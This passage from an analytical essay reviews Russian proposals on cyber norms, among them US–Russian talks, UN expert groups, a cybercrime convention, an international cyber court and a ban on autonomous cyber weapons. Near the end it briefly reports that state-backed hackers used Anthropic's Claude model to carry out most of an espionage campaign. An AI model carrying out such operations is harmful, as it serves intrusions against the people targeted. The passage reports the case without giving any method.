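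The group she wanted eventually came into being in a different form. Putin mentioned the idea again in Helsinki, without result. In June 2021 he and Joe Biden agreed to start expert consultations, mainly about ransomware gangs. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, one of the gangs that Washington had complained about. The arrests suggest that talks could be useful, at least when they concerned criminals whom neither government wished to defend. The consultations ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and Russian officials said that the United States had closed the channel. Little remained afterward even of the semi-official meetings. In *Multi-Track Diplomacy*, a PIR Center interview from Biden's presidency, the Russian scholar Andrey Kortunov said of these meetings that there was "little to talk about nowadays".

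She also proposed that the two countries restart the UN expert group, which had failed to agree in June 2017. If its members still could not agree on anything new, she wanted the UN to give the group's 2015 report a stronger official status. She had "no doubt" that this would win broad support. But General Assembly resolutions are only advisory, as she had noted in 2017, and in December 2015 the Assembly had already called on states to be guided by the report.

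The Assembly did return to the subject at the end of 2018, but it split. Russia won a vote for a new working group open to all UN members. The United States and its allies opposed it because they disliked how the Russian resolution had reworded the norms, and the United States won a vote for another small expert group. Both groups still reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the 2015 norms. In July 2025, UN members agreed on a permanent forum to follow the two groups.

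Chernenko had written that without US–Russian dialogue the world would "most likely fail to agree on any norms". Margoev repeated the sentence almost word for word. The prediction was too pessimistic, since the UN groups agreed in the spring of 2021, before Biden and Putin had started their consultations. But the groups mostly confirmed old norms, and more demanding ones might well have required the two countries to settle their differences first.

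### The paper for the Council on Foreign Relations

Several of the memo's arguments came from a longer paper that Chernenko had written in February 2018 with Oleg Demidov, a consultant to the PIR Center, and Fyodor Lukyanov, who chaired SVOP's presidium. They wrote it for the Council of Councils, an international network of think tanks run by the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. It is not publicly known which of the three came up with each proposal, but Chernenko repeated the Chinese comparison and the plan for the 2015 report in her memo, which she signed alone.

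In *Increasing International Cooperation in Cybersecurity and Adapting Cyber Norms*, Chernenko, Demidov and Lukyanov called it a misperception that the main danger was a huge state attack on power plants. They put more weight on damage to ordinary business from attacks such as the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, which together cost companies well over a billion dollars. They noted that several governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but linked NotPetya only to an unnamed "state actor". Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya the month the paper came out. Chernenko's memo five months later was about the kind of attack they had played down, presumably because she was writing for nuclear specialists.

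The paper suggested a limited US–Russian agreement on preventing dangerous military activities in cyberspace, like the 1972 accord on incidents at sea. Under that accord, American and Soviet warships stopped manoeuvring dangerously around each other and simulating attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The paper did not mention that Moscow had proposed the same thing in 2017. The comparison breaks down because a warship flies a flag, so its government cannot deny that it was there, while intelligence services design cyber operations to be deniable. Putin publicly renewed Moscow's offer in September 2020, and no agreement followed.

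**Reporting software flaws.** WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft's software that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept for its own use until somebody leaked it. Chernenko and colleagues wanted an international agreement obliging governments to report such flaws to those who can repair them. But intelligence agencies would lose some of their best tools, and nobody could check whether a rival had reported every flaw it knew about. In November 2017, the United States had published its own procedure for such decisions, which allows agencies to keep a flaw secret when they judge it valuable enough. Governments have since placed most reporting duties on companies. A Chinese rule of 2021 requires companies to tell the authorities about a flaw within two days, and Western critics suspect that it gives China's hackers flaws to exploit.

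The proposal for a cybercrime convention got furthest. The paper suggested either adapting the Budapest Convention so that Russia and China would join, or negotiating a new treaty at the UN. In 2019 Russia pushed through a resolution to start negotiations. The General Assembly adopted a convention in December 2024, and more than 60 countries, including Russia and China but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Human-rights organisations object that the convention obliges countries to help one another collect electronic evidence on a wide range of serious crimes, with safeguards that depend heavily on national law. A government that treats criticism as a serious crime could use it to pursue critics abroad, a danger the paper did not discuss.

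The paper proposed an international cyber court in which the accuser would present its evidence, the accused state would answer, and independent experts would assess both. According to the paper, such a court could settle the dispute over the 2016 election. The idea would appeal to anyone who, like Chernenko, had found the public evidence insufficient. But the accuser would have to show how its spies obtained the evidence, and the accused would have to accept a verdict against itself. The United States took the election case to its own courts instead, and Russia rejected the charges. No international cyber court exists. The paper also proposed that engineers change the internet's basic protocols to make attacks easier to trace, although this would make dissidents easier to trace too.

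The proposal closest to AI governance was a **ban on autonomous cyber weapons**, meaning those that act without human involvement. Its example was MonsterMind, an American programme that Snowden had described, which would detect an incoming attack, block it and possibly strike back automatically. Because attackers often work through computers in uninvolved countries, an automatic counterattack could hit the wrong people.

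That reason is sound, but "without human involvement" is a poor boundary. WannaCry spread by itself once its makers released it, and so does much simpler malware, while ordinary defensive software also has to act faster than a person can. AI has made the boundary harder to draw. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign. People still approved a few important steps, so a ban on weapons with no human involvement would not have covered it.

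The authors hoped to take the matter to the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Those talks concern weapons that strike physical targets, so they were an awkward place to negotiate limits on software.

Chernenko does not appear to have developed the idea at the PIR Center. The think tank held a seminar on AI and international security with MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, in late 2025. PIR Center (2025) named the speaker, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, and four students who asked questions, but not Chernenko, though she could have been in the audience.
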